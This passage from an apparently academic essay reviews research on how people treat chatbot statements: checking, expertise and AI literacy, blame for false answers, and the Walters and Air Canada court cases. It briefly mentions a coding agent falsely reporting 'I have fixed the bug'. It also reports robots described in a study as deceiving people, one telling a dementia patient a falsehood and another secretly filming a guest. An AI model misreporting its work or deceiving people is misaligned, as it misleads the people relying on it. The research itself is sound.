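None of this shows that skipping the check is a good decision. The swimmer's 3% is her own estimate, and she learns about an error only if she checks the answer or suffers the consequences. If the opening times are wrong, she soon finds the doors locked. But a wrong date in a history essay may never come to light, so someone who rarely checks such things can go on believing the chatbot is nearly always right. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 19% said they had received no false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Some of them may have missed the errors, since participants in the experiment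 were poor at telling wrong answers from right ones.

Checking would be better evidence of how people take a chatbot's answers if researchers held constant the error rate, the stakes and the effort of checking. They could give participants a chatbot with a known record of 97 right answers in 100 and a small payment for each correct final answer. For half of the participants, the chatbot would end every answer with "I've checked this, and I'm sure." Researchers would tell them that it adds this line to every answer, right or wrong. A participant who treats the chatbot as an instrument would learn nothing from the line and should check as often as she would without it. Someone who checks less because of the line is responding to the assurance itself, like the interviewee who thought high confidence meant the work had been done for her.

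## Differences by expertise, AI literacy and task

Whether a chatbot's answer is worth checking depends partly on how likely it is to be wrong, and some people can judge that better than others. A nurse may spot a bad answer about blood pressure without knowing how a language model works. An engineer who trains language models may not know enough about blood pressure to notice the error, and a teenager who talks to ChatGPT every day may know little about blood pressure or language models.

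Knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI, familiarity and the kind of task can all change how much people rely on an answer. Most studies of these differences measure how accurate people think the answer is, not whether they take it as a sincere claim. The evidence that people differ in how they take chatbot statements would be much stronger if people who thought a chatbot equally accurate still disagreed about whether it could lie to them.

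### Patients and doctors

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well people without medical training judge medical answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were only doubtful.

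Next, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | GPT-3, accurate | GPT-3, inaccurate | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Readers trusted the inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers and said they were about as likely to follow them. The quality of the writing may partly explain this, since readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and one doctor's advice on taping a football player's fingers is full of typos.

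These ratings can't show how people take a chatbot's statements, because the readers didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the answers. The researchers told them to imagine asking their own doctor. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time.

In a third experiment, 100 people read answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had really written them. Readers trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in the inaccurate ones. This could be because people think a doctor vouches for an answer in a way that an AI doesn't, or just because they expect doctors to know more about medicine.

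Shekar and colleagues also compared two small groups of physicians. Three who knew which answers came from GPT-3 rated them as less accurate and less complete than the doctors' answers. Six others, who didn't know, rated both sets about equally. The researchers conclude that physicians are biased against AI, although the two groups may have had different standards. If there is such a bias, it also affects the main result, because the three physicians who knew the source were among the four who had originally sorted GPT-3's answers. Some answers labeled "inaccurate" may therefore have been better than the label suggests.

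Shekar and colleagues asked both physicians and the public about the quality of the answers, but nobody seems to have asked experts and novices whether the same false chatbot answer would count as a lie. A doctor who rejects the answer might still think the chatbot made a claim, just as she would if a junior colleague had given it.

### Knowing enough to check

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least weekly. Participants described examples of this use and said whether they had thought critically each time. They were more likely to say yes when they were confident that they could do the task without AI, with the odds about 30% higher for each extra point on a five-point confidence scale. Confidence in their ability to evaluate the output showed a similar association.

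Fifty-eight participants mentioned difficulty checking the output even when they wanted to, for instance because they didn't know enough about the subject. One said it is hard to tell whether the AI is right on an unfamiliar topic, such as a translation or a maths problem. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), fluent AI answers encourage people, especially novices, to accept them instead of verifying them.

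In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment in which 249 people answered logic questions, those who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI system's advice. Even experienced professionals don't always check what a chatbot tells them. Schwartz had been a lawyer for 30 years when he filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Experts and novices could differ in these ways even if they have the same idea of what a chatbot is. An expert can often check an answer at a glance, while a novice has to look it up. The expert would catch a colleague's mistakes more easily for the same reason.

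### Tested knowledge of AI

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) generally found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. Their paper, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, also shows that most people expect the opposite. In each of four groups they surveyed, between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would be more receptive. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

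The first study compared 27 countries, and the other six tested individuals with multiple-choice questions. In one of those six, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and said how they would use a chatbot for four assignments, including writing a poem. The five options ranged from not using it to submitting its work unchanged. Students who got four fewer questions right scored about 0.2 points higher on this scale. The second-highest option was to let the chatbot do the assignment and then fact-check it, so the scale mixes willingness to use AI with willingness to trust it unchecked.

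Tully and colleagues think that AI appeals to people who know less about it because it seems magical to them. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored low on AI literacy agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. But they also feared AI more and rated it as less capable than high scorers did, so they can't have been keener on it because they thought it more capable.

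The researchers suggest that people who know little about AI are more likely to credit it with human attributes, such as emotions or beliefs, when it does something that seems to require them. If so, people who know little about AI would be more likely to interpret chatbot statements differently from those who know more. But the studies measured whether AI seemed magical, not whether participants thought it believed anything, and people can find AI magical without thinking that it believes what it says.

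The link was also weak in that study. People who answered four more of the 17 questions correctly scored only about 0.16 points lower on enthusiasm for AI, on a seven-point scale. The link was stronger in a representative American sample, where people who answered four more of the 25 questions correctly scored about 0.4 points lower on preference for AI over a human for tasks such as inventing a funny story.

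Stephen Downes objects on his website that the result depends on how one defines AI literacy. The 25-question test covers how AI works, where companies use it and how governments regulate it, and someone could know the regulations without knowing why chatbots invent references. But the result held when Tully and colleagues analysed the questions on technical understanding, limitations and ethics separately.

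The researchers measured what people already knew, without trying to teach them anything. Chen and colleagues taught people a little AI literacy with a video about next-word prediction, which seems to have affected people's views of how reliable a chatbot is more than their views of what a chatbot is.

### Self-rated knowledge and overconfidence

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* that people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident when using AI, which seems at first to contradict Tully and colleagues. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, participants solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

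Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated understanding explained about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, did not correlate significantly with overestimation.

One of the researchers quoted in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* overstates the finding by saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants assessed their own AI literacy after doing the problems, and a person who overrates her test score may also overrate her knowledge of AI. The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports that researchers at Monash University found that students overestimated their ability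 to use AI tools.

AI may not have caused the overestimation. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised participants extra money for judging their scores accurately. The 245 who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points on average, and the 207 who worked without it overestimated theirs by 3.9. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, participants on average did better on a final test than they had predicted, whether or not they had used AI.

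The findings of Tully and colleagues and of Fernandes and colleagues are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI and asked how much they wanted to use it. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI, had them use it, and compared their actual scores with the scores they guessed. A software engineer could do well on Tully and colleagues' test, prefer to write his own wedding speech, and still overestimate how many logic problems he had solved with ChatGPT's help. The high scorers in Tully and colleagues' study also thought AI was more capable, so they might overestimate their results when they do use it.

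Participants' descriptions of how they used ChatGPT are better evidence of whether they thought it had told them anything than their estimates of their own scores. Fernandes and colleagues put 59% of participants in a group that relied heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Another 22% used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13% described it as a partner, with phrases like "we did this".

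The partner group overestimated their scores by about five points, compared with about four in the group that relied heavily on ChatGPT. Perhaps people who see ChatGPT as a colleague believe it more readily, but the partner group had only 31 people, and their saying "we" is weak evidence of how they saw it, since drivers also say "we made it" about themselves and an old car. Fernandes and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether people who claimed to know more about AI were less likely to call ChatGPT a partner.

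### Familiarity through use

Frequent users don't necessarily know more about AI. In one of Tully and colleagues' studies, 401 people said how often in the previous six months they had used various AI tools, including image generators and writing assistants. Those who scored lower on the literacy test had used the tools more often, even after the researchers accounted for general knowledge and willingness to adopt new technology.

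Evidence is mixed on whether frequent users see more of a mind in chatbots. In Colombatto and Fleming's 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings for consciousness. A year later, Colombatto and colleagues found this pattern only among users of companion apps. Neither result shows whether using a chatbot leads people to see a mind in it, because people who already see one may enjoy talking to it more. Heyselaar suggests that social responses to machines fade as the novelty wears off, in which case more use would have the opposite effect, at least on politeness.

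Frequent users seem to trust chatbots more, as the Reuters Institute found for news. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants said that good experiences had taught them to rely on AI for certain tasks. One said ChatGPT usually gives good answers when asked for "straightforward factual information". People learn to trust reliable instruments and reliable colleagues in the same way.

It is less clear whether frequent users check answers less often. Lee and colleagues surveyed only people who used AI at work every week, and Warren and colleagues only people who used a chatbot at least monthly, so neither survey allows a comparison with people who have barely tried one. A better study would follow new users for a year and record how often they check and how they react to errors. If they only learn how accurate the chatbot is, they should check more the more errors they run into. If they also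 come to see the chatbot differently, they should change their minds about whether it can be blamed for a false answer.

### Confidence, stakes and the kind of task

Lee and colleagues asked each worker for three examples of using AI, if possible one each for creating something, finding or working with information, and getting advice. Workers said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples. The type of task made no significant difference to whether they said this.

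Confidence in the AI's ability to do the particular task mattered more. Each extra point on the five-point scale roughly halved the odds that a worker reported thinking critically. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers had taken this confidence into account. They asked, "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?", so the finding is about expected reliability, which also affects how closely people check a human colleague's work.

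Many workers mentioned the stakes when explaining what they had done, although the survey didn't ask them to rate the stakes. Possible bad outcomes were a reason to think critically for 116 participants. A pharmacist, for instance, double-checked a professional development record because a mistake might lead to suspension. Another 55 said that some tasks, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting, were too trivial to need critical thought. Time also mattered. A salesperson with a daily quota said they had little time to think about the results.

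The workers were reporting on their own critical thinking, and the researchers had first shown them examples of it, which may have made them readier to report it. The three task types are also very broad. "Information" covers both looking up a fact and summarising a document, and "creation" covers emails, pictures and computer code, so averaging within a type could easily hide differences between tasks.

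Other research from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough comparison of narrower tasks.

| Task | What researchers found | Does it show a different construal? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | People in Pew's study rarely opened the sources of Google's AI summaries | No, the answer may not have been worth checking |
| Getting advice | Warren and colleagues' participants trusted an answer about a drug less than one about a plant | No, the stakes and the difficulty differed |
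| Drafting | Claude users checked facts less often when it produced something like a document or an app | Possibly, if they saw the result as material to edit |
| Coding | Potts and Sudhof found more objections in conversations about software | No, errors in code are easier to notice |
| Role-play | Character.AI users complained that bots forgot which character they were playing | Yes, they were judging a performance |

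The rows come from different people using different systems, so the table can't show how one person's attitude changes between tasks. Nobody seems to have tested that by using the same false statement in each task. A chatbot could write "The museum is free on Sundays" when answering a question, helping to plan a weekend, drafting an invitation, coding a web page and writing a character's line in a story. Researchers could then ask the same people whether the chatbot had lied or made a mistake in each case, and whether it should take the statement back.

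The answers would probably differ, but not always because of how people think of chatbots. When someone asks ChatGPT to draft an email to a customer, the sentence "I'm sorry for the delay" becomes the user's apology if she sends it, not ChatGPT's. One of Lee and colleagues' participants made sure that an email sounded as if they had written it themselves. People treat a human speechwriter's draft much the same way, so the experiment would need a version with a human assistant in each role.

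Tully and colleagues' last study gives another reason not to generalise from one task. The researchers asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer an AI or a human for various jobs. People who knew less about AI were more willing to choose it for jobs that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but less willing to choose it for related jobs that didn't seem to need them, such as fact-checking for a news outlet. A study that used only one of these jobs could therefore find that AI literacy makes people either more or less receptive.

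A single coding task can produce both code and statements about that code. One of Lee and colleagues' participants had Claude write code for a web application, ran it to check for errors and then watched how it worked. The code itself isn't a claim, and running it tests whether it works. But coding agents also report on their work, and a report such as "I have fixed the bug" can be true or false. A developer who contradicts such a report, as one in *SWE-chat* did, is disputing a statement, regardless of what they think produced it.

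## Whom people blame for false chatbot statements

Whom people blame for a chatbot's false statement is evidence of how they took it, because speakers, unlike instruments, are responsible for what they assert. Suppose a beekeeper asks the chatbot on a supplier's website how far to dilute a mite treatment, and she loses two hives because it gives the wrong figure. Blaming the chatbot would best suggest that she took its answer as a sincere claim, but she could also blame the supplier, the company that built the software, or herself for not reading the bottle.

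Zhan and colleagues asked ChatGPT users whom they held responsible for misleading answers. Most other experiments on blame and AI are about harmful actions, not false statements.

### Machines that make their own decisions

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions the season was dry and many people fell ill, and in others it was so rainy that nobody did. Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

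Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, especially when people fell ill. Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They couldn't test this, because they asked only how much blame Jarvis deserved.

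Participants were also about as willing to say that the company knew about the pollution as that the employee did. So people can hold something answerable, and credit it with knowledge, without thinking that it has a brain. This supports the version of the claim reading in which a chatbot makes claims without being anything like a person. However, unlike a chatbot, a company has human staff who know things.

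The same experiment included "knew" in scare quotes as a weaker description of the robot's state of mind. Participants didn't favour the weaker wordings more for the robot than for the employee or the company. But they didn't reject them outright, since they rated all four wordings almost alike.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked about both the machine and the human in charge of it. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general named Smith who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants were told that the pilot was a human called Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

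Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions but divided the responsibility differently. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference. They held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2, by 0.65 standard deviations. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and the general was about the same in both versions, as if participants had shifted blame from the machine to its commander.

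On the seven-point scale, participants rated EMEX2's moral responsibility above the midpoint on average in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher whose thought experiment inspired the story, had written that people typically "baulk at the idea" of a morally responsible machine. These participants mostly didn't, even though a separate question about causal responsibility let them say that EMEX2 merely caused the deaths.

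*Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* (Kneer and Loi, 2025), a preprint from the NIHAI project, reports a similar result outside the military. Its experiments covered five areas where people use AI and had 1,276 participants in total. Participants held AI systems less responsible for harm than humans, but blamed the supervisors of an AI system more than the supervisors of a human.

The preprint also compares trust in an AI system with trust in a human expert of equal ability. Specifying equal ability matters because someone who trusts a chatbot less than a doctor may only be recognising that the doctor is better at medicine. About half of the participants trusted the two equally, though the share varied considerably between the five areas. Like reliance, equal trust fits both the claim reading and the text reading.

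### Blame with nobody to punish

Both papers address a worry philosophers call the responsibility gap. If a machine learns for itself, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them seems unfair. Blaming the machine seems pointless. In the beekeeper's case, nobody at the software company wrote the wrong figure, and the supplier may have tested the chatbot carefully, so perhaps nobody deserves the blame.

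The philosopher John Danaher predicted that people would want to blame and punish somebody even when nobody is a fitting target, and called this mismatch a retribution gap. Kneer and Loi conclude that ordinary people don't perceive a responsibility gap, since they readily find someone or something to hold responsible, but that retribution gaps are a real possibility. Sparrow thinks a machine can't be a fitting target for punishment because it can't suffer. People who blame a chatbot may therefore want a punishment that nobody can impose. The evidence for this is indirect, because Kneer and Christen asked participants who was responsible, not whom they would punish.

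If people blame a chatbot that they can't sensibly punish, they may still be taking its statements as sincere claims. A speaker can be answerable for an assertion even if nobody can fine or imprison her.

But blaming a machine isn't good evidence for the claim reading either, because people also blame machines for acts that aren't assertions, such as dropping a bomb or spreading fertiliser. Kneer's hotel robot did say something false, and participants blamed it about as much as a human receptionist. But in that story, as in the ones about Jarvis and EMEX2, the researchers specified that the machine made its own decisions. Kneer and Christen add that people may overestimate what autonomous systems can do, or may blame them out of a habit of explaining behaviour by intentions, without thinking the systems have any.

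### What people say about real chatbots

People are much less willing to hold existing chatbots responsible. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people how far chatbots have control over, and responsibility for, what they do and its consequences. The average rating was 2.53 out of 7. Participants then explained their ratings in their own words, and three explanations were common:

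- A chatbot is just code that does what its programming makes it do (39%).
- Humans create and control chatbots, and users should check the output (31%).
- A chatbot is a machine without consciousness or emotions (30%).

Some answers fell under more than one heading. The percentages match 77, 60 and 59 of the 195 people the researchers first recruited, so they seem to include pilot participants and others the researchers left out of the main analysis. That probably makes little difference to the overall results.

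The first two explanations fit the text reading well. One participant wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible", which is what people would say about a badly designed satnav. The third is harder to place. Another participant, who wrote that AI "should not be held responsible for its actions until it is proven sentient", denies that chatbots are morally responsible, which is not quite the same as denying that they make claims. A four-year-old who says the shop is shut has made a claim, and her father may correct her, but few people would hold her morally responsible if he relied on what she said and it was false.

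The rating question was also very broad, covering what chatbots think, feel and do without singling out what they state. A participant could reasonably answer "no control" with all of this in mind and still complain that a chatbot had told her something false.

In the main part of the experiment, participants saw a woman called Alice catch a chatbot in one of three mistakes. It gave the wrong time for a booking, suggested nursing or teaching when she said she liked solving problems, or cited a journal article that doesn't exist. Participants then chose between apologies in pairs. The apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", one with an explanation, and one that dwelt on the trouble caused to Alice. Each came with the same correction of the mistake.

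Overall, participants preferred explanations, but about 12% of those who rejected one objected that the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame. In the careers conversation, for example, the chatbot attributed its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data. That explanation is true of language models in general, and people who think a chatbot is just code should find it adequate. Calling it an excuse suggests that the chatbot should have taken the blame itself.

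These objectors may have been among the minority who hold chatbots responsible, or they may have been judging the conversation as a piece of writing, as a reader might call a character's apology weak. Another result makes the second possibility more plausible. Participants who credited chatbots with less agency, which included understanding feelings and telling right from wrong, were more likely to choose the apology that focused on Alice's trouble. If they had cared whether the chatbot was really sorry, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps they found a considerate script more pleasant to read, regardless of who or what produced it.

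When the chatbot invented an article, participants had no clear preference between apologies. They were less willing to trust its next answer after this mistake than after the wrong booking time, but not significantly more inclined to be angry or stop using it. Anger would have been better evidence than lost trust that participants thought the chatbot had wronged Alice, though not conclusive, since people also get angry with machines such as printers.

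### A robot that lies and a robot that records

Blame may also depend on whether the machine says something false or deceives people in another way. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 498 people each answered questions about one of three robots. A care robot tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, though it has information that he is dead. A robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. A robot in a shop claims it will be sore from lifting a couch. Participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, then whether anyone else had been deceptive.

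| Number of participants | False answer to Maria | Secret filming | Claim to be sore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the story | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Called the robot's behaviour deceptive | 93 | 117 | 92 |
| Said nobody else deceived | 132 | 32 | 123 |
| Named a programmer or developer | 36 | 16 | 21 |
| Named an owner, manager or provider | 4 | 111 | 4 |

When the robot filmed the guest, most people also accused the property's owner or manager, but when it said something false, most accused no one besides the robot. At first sight, this suggests that people attribute a robot's words to the robot itself but see its hidden camera as someone else's device.

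The 132 people in the first column include participants who thought that nobody had deceived Maria. Only 93 called the robot's answer deceptive. Given the totals, at least 56 participants, or about a third, must have thought that only the robot deceived her. On average, participants approved of the answer, usually because it spared Maria pain, so even those who called it deceptive may not have blamed anyone.

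The stories also differ in who gains from the deception. A landlord has obvious reasons to film guests, but nobody in the story about Maria has a comparable motive. To separate the effect of speech from that of filming, the researchers would need a story in which the landlord's robot tells the guest, "There are no cameras here." If participants still blamed mainly the landlord, the difference between the first two columns would be due more to his motives than to whether the robot spoke.

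People may know that a robot's words come from its programmers without accusing those programmers of deception. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that many participants mentioned the robot's programming when they tried to justify what it did. Among those who mentioned it, 62% in the story about the sore robot and 43% in Maria's story named no other deceiver. They may have thought that a programmer who builds a robot to chat isn't deceiving anyone in particular, just as a novelist isn't lying by writing a character who lies.

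### When the answer cites a news outlet

When an AI answer about the news is false, people could also blame the outlet it cites. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test in which journalists in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.

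The journalists judged accuracy, but the BBC also studied whom the public holds responsible for errors in AI summaries. According to ASIS, an association for security professionals, the BBC found that people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible. Many also expected publishers and regulators to step in when summaries go wrong.

Readers can therefore partly blame a newspaper for a sentence it never published. They may think the assistant is passing on the newspaper's claim, as Schwartz said he thought ChatGPT was finding real court decisions.

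However, people may also blame a news source when a human misquotes it. If a neighbour says, "The BBC says the bridge is closed", and it turns out to be open, a driver who has made a long detour may well be annoyed with the BBC. She may also be annoyed with the neighbour once she learns that he got the story wrong. People who call a source "at least partly responsible" may likewise also blame whoever misquoted it. Readers could also blame a newspaper for a different reason, such as letting AI companies use its articles without making sure the companies quoted them properly.

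Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing readers the original article after the faulty summary. Readers who had blamed the newspaper for getting the facts wrong should change their minds when they see that its article was correct. If they then blamed the assistant for misreporting the article, their reaction would resemble the driver's complaint about her neighbour. If they blamed the technology company instead, they would seem to be treating the assistant more like a faulty loudspeaker.

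### Blaming the employer as well as the speaker

People may blame a company for a chatbot's false statement and still take the statement as a claim. So the answers Ashktorab and colleagues collected, and the half of Zhan and colleagues' participants who blamed ChatGPT's designers, don't show that most people don't take chatbot statements as claims. If a human employee had given the beekeeper the wrong figure, she might still blame the supplier, either because it should have trained him better or because a shop has to stand by what its staff tell customers. She would still think that the employee told her something false.

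Kneer and Christen's results show that people also blame a superior in this way when a human did the deed. Their Japanese participants clearly held the general responsible for sending Woods as well as for sending EMEX2. Participants blamed the general more for sending the machine, but this doesn't prove that they saw it as a mere weapon. An employer who leaves a trainee to advise customers alone usually deserves more blame for a mistake than one who leaves an expert, even though a trainee can make claims.

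Fictionalists can blame the company too. According to HERA, Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can still be responsible for harm their chatbots contribute to, because they keep meaningful control and oversight of the chatbots after release.

A fairer test would compare the beekeeper's chatbot with an employee and a printed leaflet. All three would give the same wrong figure, and the supplier's manual would contain the right one. Participants would divide 100 points of blame among the source of the figure, the supplier and the beekeeper. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look.

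| Source of the wrong figure | Blame for the source | Blame for the supplier | Blame for the beekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Leaflet | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Chatbot | 25 | 60 | 15 |

The chatbot's average could mean that everyone sees it as something between an employee and a leaflet, or that half of the participants treat it exactly like the employee and half exactly like the leaflet. Researchers would have to look at individual answers to find out. Similarly, EMEX2's average near the middle of the scale might combine one group who held it fully responsible with another who found the idea absurd.

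Asking participants who should take the statement back might be more informative than asking whom they blame. Suppose the manual itself contains a misprint, and the employee reads the figure out correctly. He has done nothing wrong, but if the beekeeper comes back he should still admit that what he told her was false. A leaflet with the same misprint just needs replacing. If participants excused the chatbot then, but still thought that it, and not only the supplier, should withdraw the figure, they would be treating it as a speaker. The researchers should tell participants that the supplier has already sent the beekeeper the right figure. Otherwise, participants may want the chatbot to correct itself only so that she can treat her remaining hives.

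## Court rulings on how readers take chatbot statements

If the beekeeper sued over her hives, a judge would have to decide who must pay for the chatbot's mistake. In a defamation case, where someone sues over a false statement that harms their reputation, the judge also has to consider how readers would take the words. A satirical article saying that the mayor eats kittens doesn't defame him, because no reasonable reader would take it as stating a fact. This test is close to the question of how people construe a statement. It distinguishes the pretense reading from the other two, but it can't tell us which of those two a reader holds. For example, a bank clerk can take a computer-generated credit report as stating facts about a borrower without thinking that the computer has told her anything.

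### A journalist's question about a lawsuit

According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), *Walters v. OpenAI* was the first defamation suit against an AI developer over a fabricated answer. It arose from a conversation on May 3, 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edits a news site about guns, wanted a summary of a legal complaint. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed the complaint against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the group's board and, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), already had the complaint and a press release about the lawsuit.

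OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the conversation. The company's lawyers wrote it to win the case, but they quote the chat log and Riehl's sworn testimony. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT a link to the document. It replied that it couldn't access the internet or read documents. When he entered the link again, it summarized a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. On his third attempt, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. Walters had never been the treasurer, and nobody had sued him for embezzlement.

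Riehl had twice agreed to terms of use warning that answers might not accurately reflect real people or facts, and he had seen a similar warning that stayed below the text box throughout the conversation. He also admitted that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before.

He testified that he knew at once the summary was wrong. Even so, he asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters, looked online for accusations against him and found none. He searched for the case number, which belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then phoned the head of the foundation, who told him the story was completely made up. According to Loeb & Loeb, it took him an hour and a half to establish this.

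Riehl went back to ChatGPT and asked it to explain its answer, to see whether it would identify the answer as false. ChatGPT again described the complaint against Walters as genuine. Like the WildChat user who asked for the full passage from Pausanias, Riehl was testing an answer he had already rejected.

However, according to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. So for a while he thought the accusation might be real, even though he knew it wasn't in the document he had sent. That would explain why he searched the web for accusations against a friend. He may have thought of ChatGPT as an informant with access to secret files, or as a search tool that had retrieved the wrong file.

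### How the judge used the warnings and his disbelief

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the person. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's answer that way. She cited the warnings, Riehl's earlier experience, and ChatGPT's replies that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period in question.

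The judge also relied on what Riehl himself believed. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes her as writing that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output was stating actual facts "without attempting to verify it". In Goldman's summary, the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl didn't believe it.

This reasoning confuses whether a statement presents something as a fact with whether it is believable. Readers can easily separate the two, as jurors do whenever they disbelieve a witness. The law has a good reason to care about belief, since an accusation that nobody believes does little harm to a reputation. But Riehl's disbelief is not evidence that he took the answer as anything other than a claim. OpenAI's lawyers went further than the judge and wrote that by the end he knew ChatGPT "had made no factual statement about Walters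 at all", although Riehl had typed that the answer was completely false.

The lawyers also cited a case about a television broadcast that described a news network as paid Russian propaganda. The court in that case decided that reasonable viewers would not take this as an assertion of objective fact. The case is a better example of a statement that people don't take as a factual claim, because viewers can recognise exaggeration. ChatGPT's answer showed no signs of exaggeration and read like a dry summary of a lawsuit, with a defendant, a job title and a list of allegations.

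Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but" and then repeats the rumour. The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, since a speaker who hedges does commit herself to less. But a gossip who hedges one rumour gives her listeners a reason to doubt that rumour in particular, whereas users can't tell which answers to doubt from a notice that appears below every answer, right or wrong.

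Cason had two other grounds for her decision. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew the answer was probably false, and he admitted that the answer hadn't harmed him. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the three grounds were independent, so OpenAI would have won whatever Cason had concluded about how readers would take the answer. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He adds that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. There is no sign that Walters appealed.

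### A customer who believed the chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Unlike Riehl, Moffatt had no inside knowledge. The chatbot indicated that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. This contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described in Sookman, 2024).

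Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) gives the damages as $650.88.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Low (2024) quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. The case is best known for this separate-entity argument, though Air Canada may not have meant to make it.

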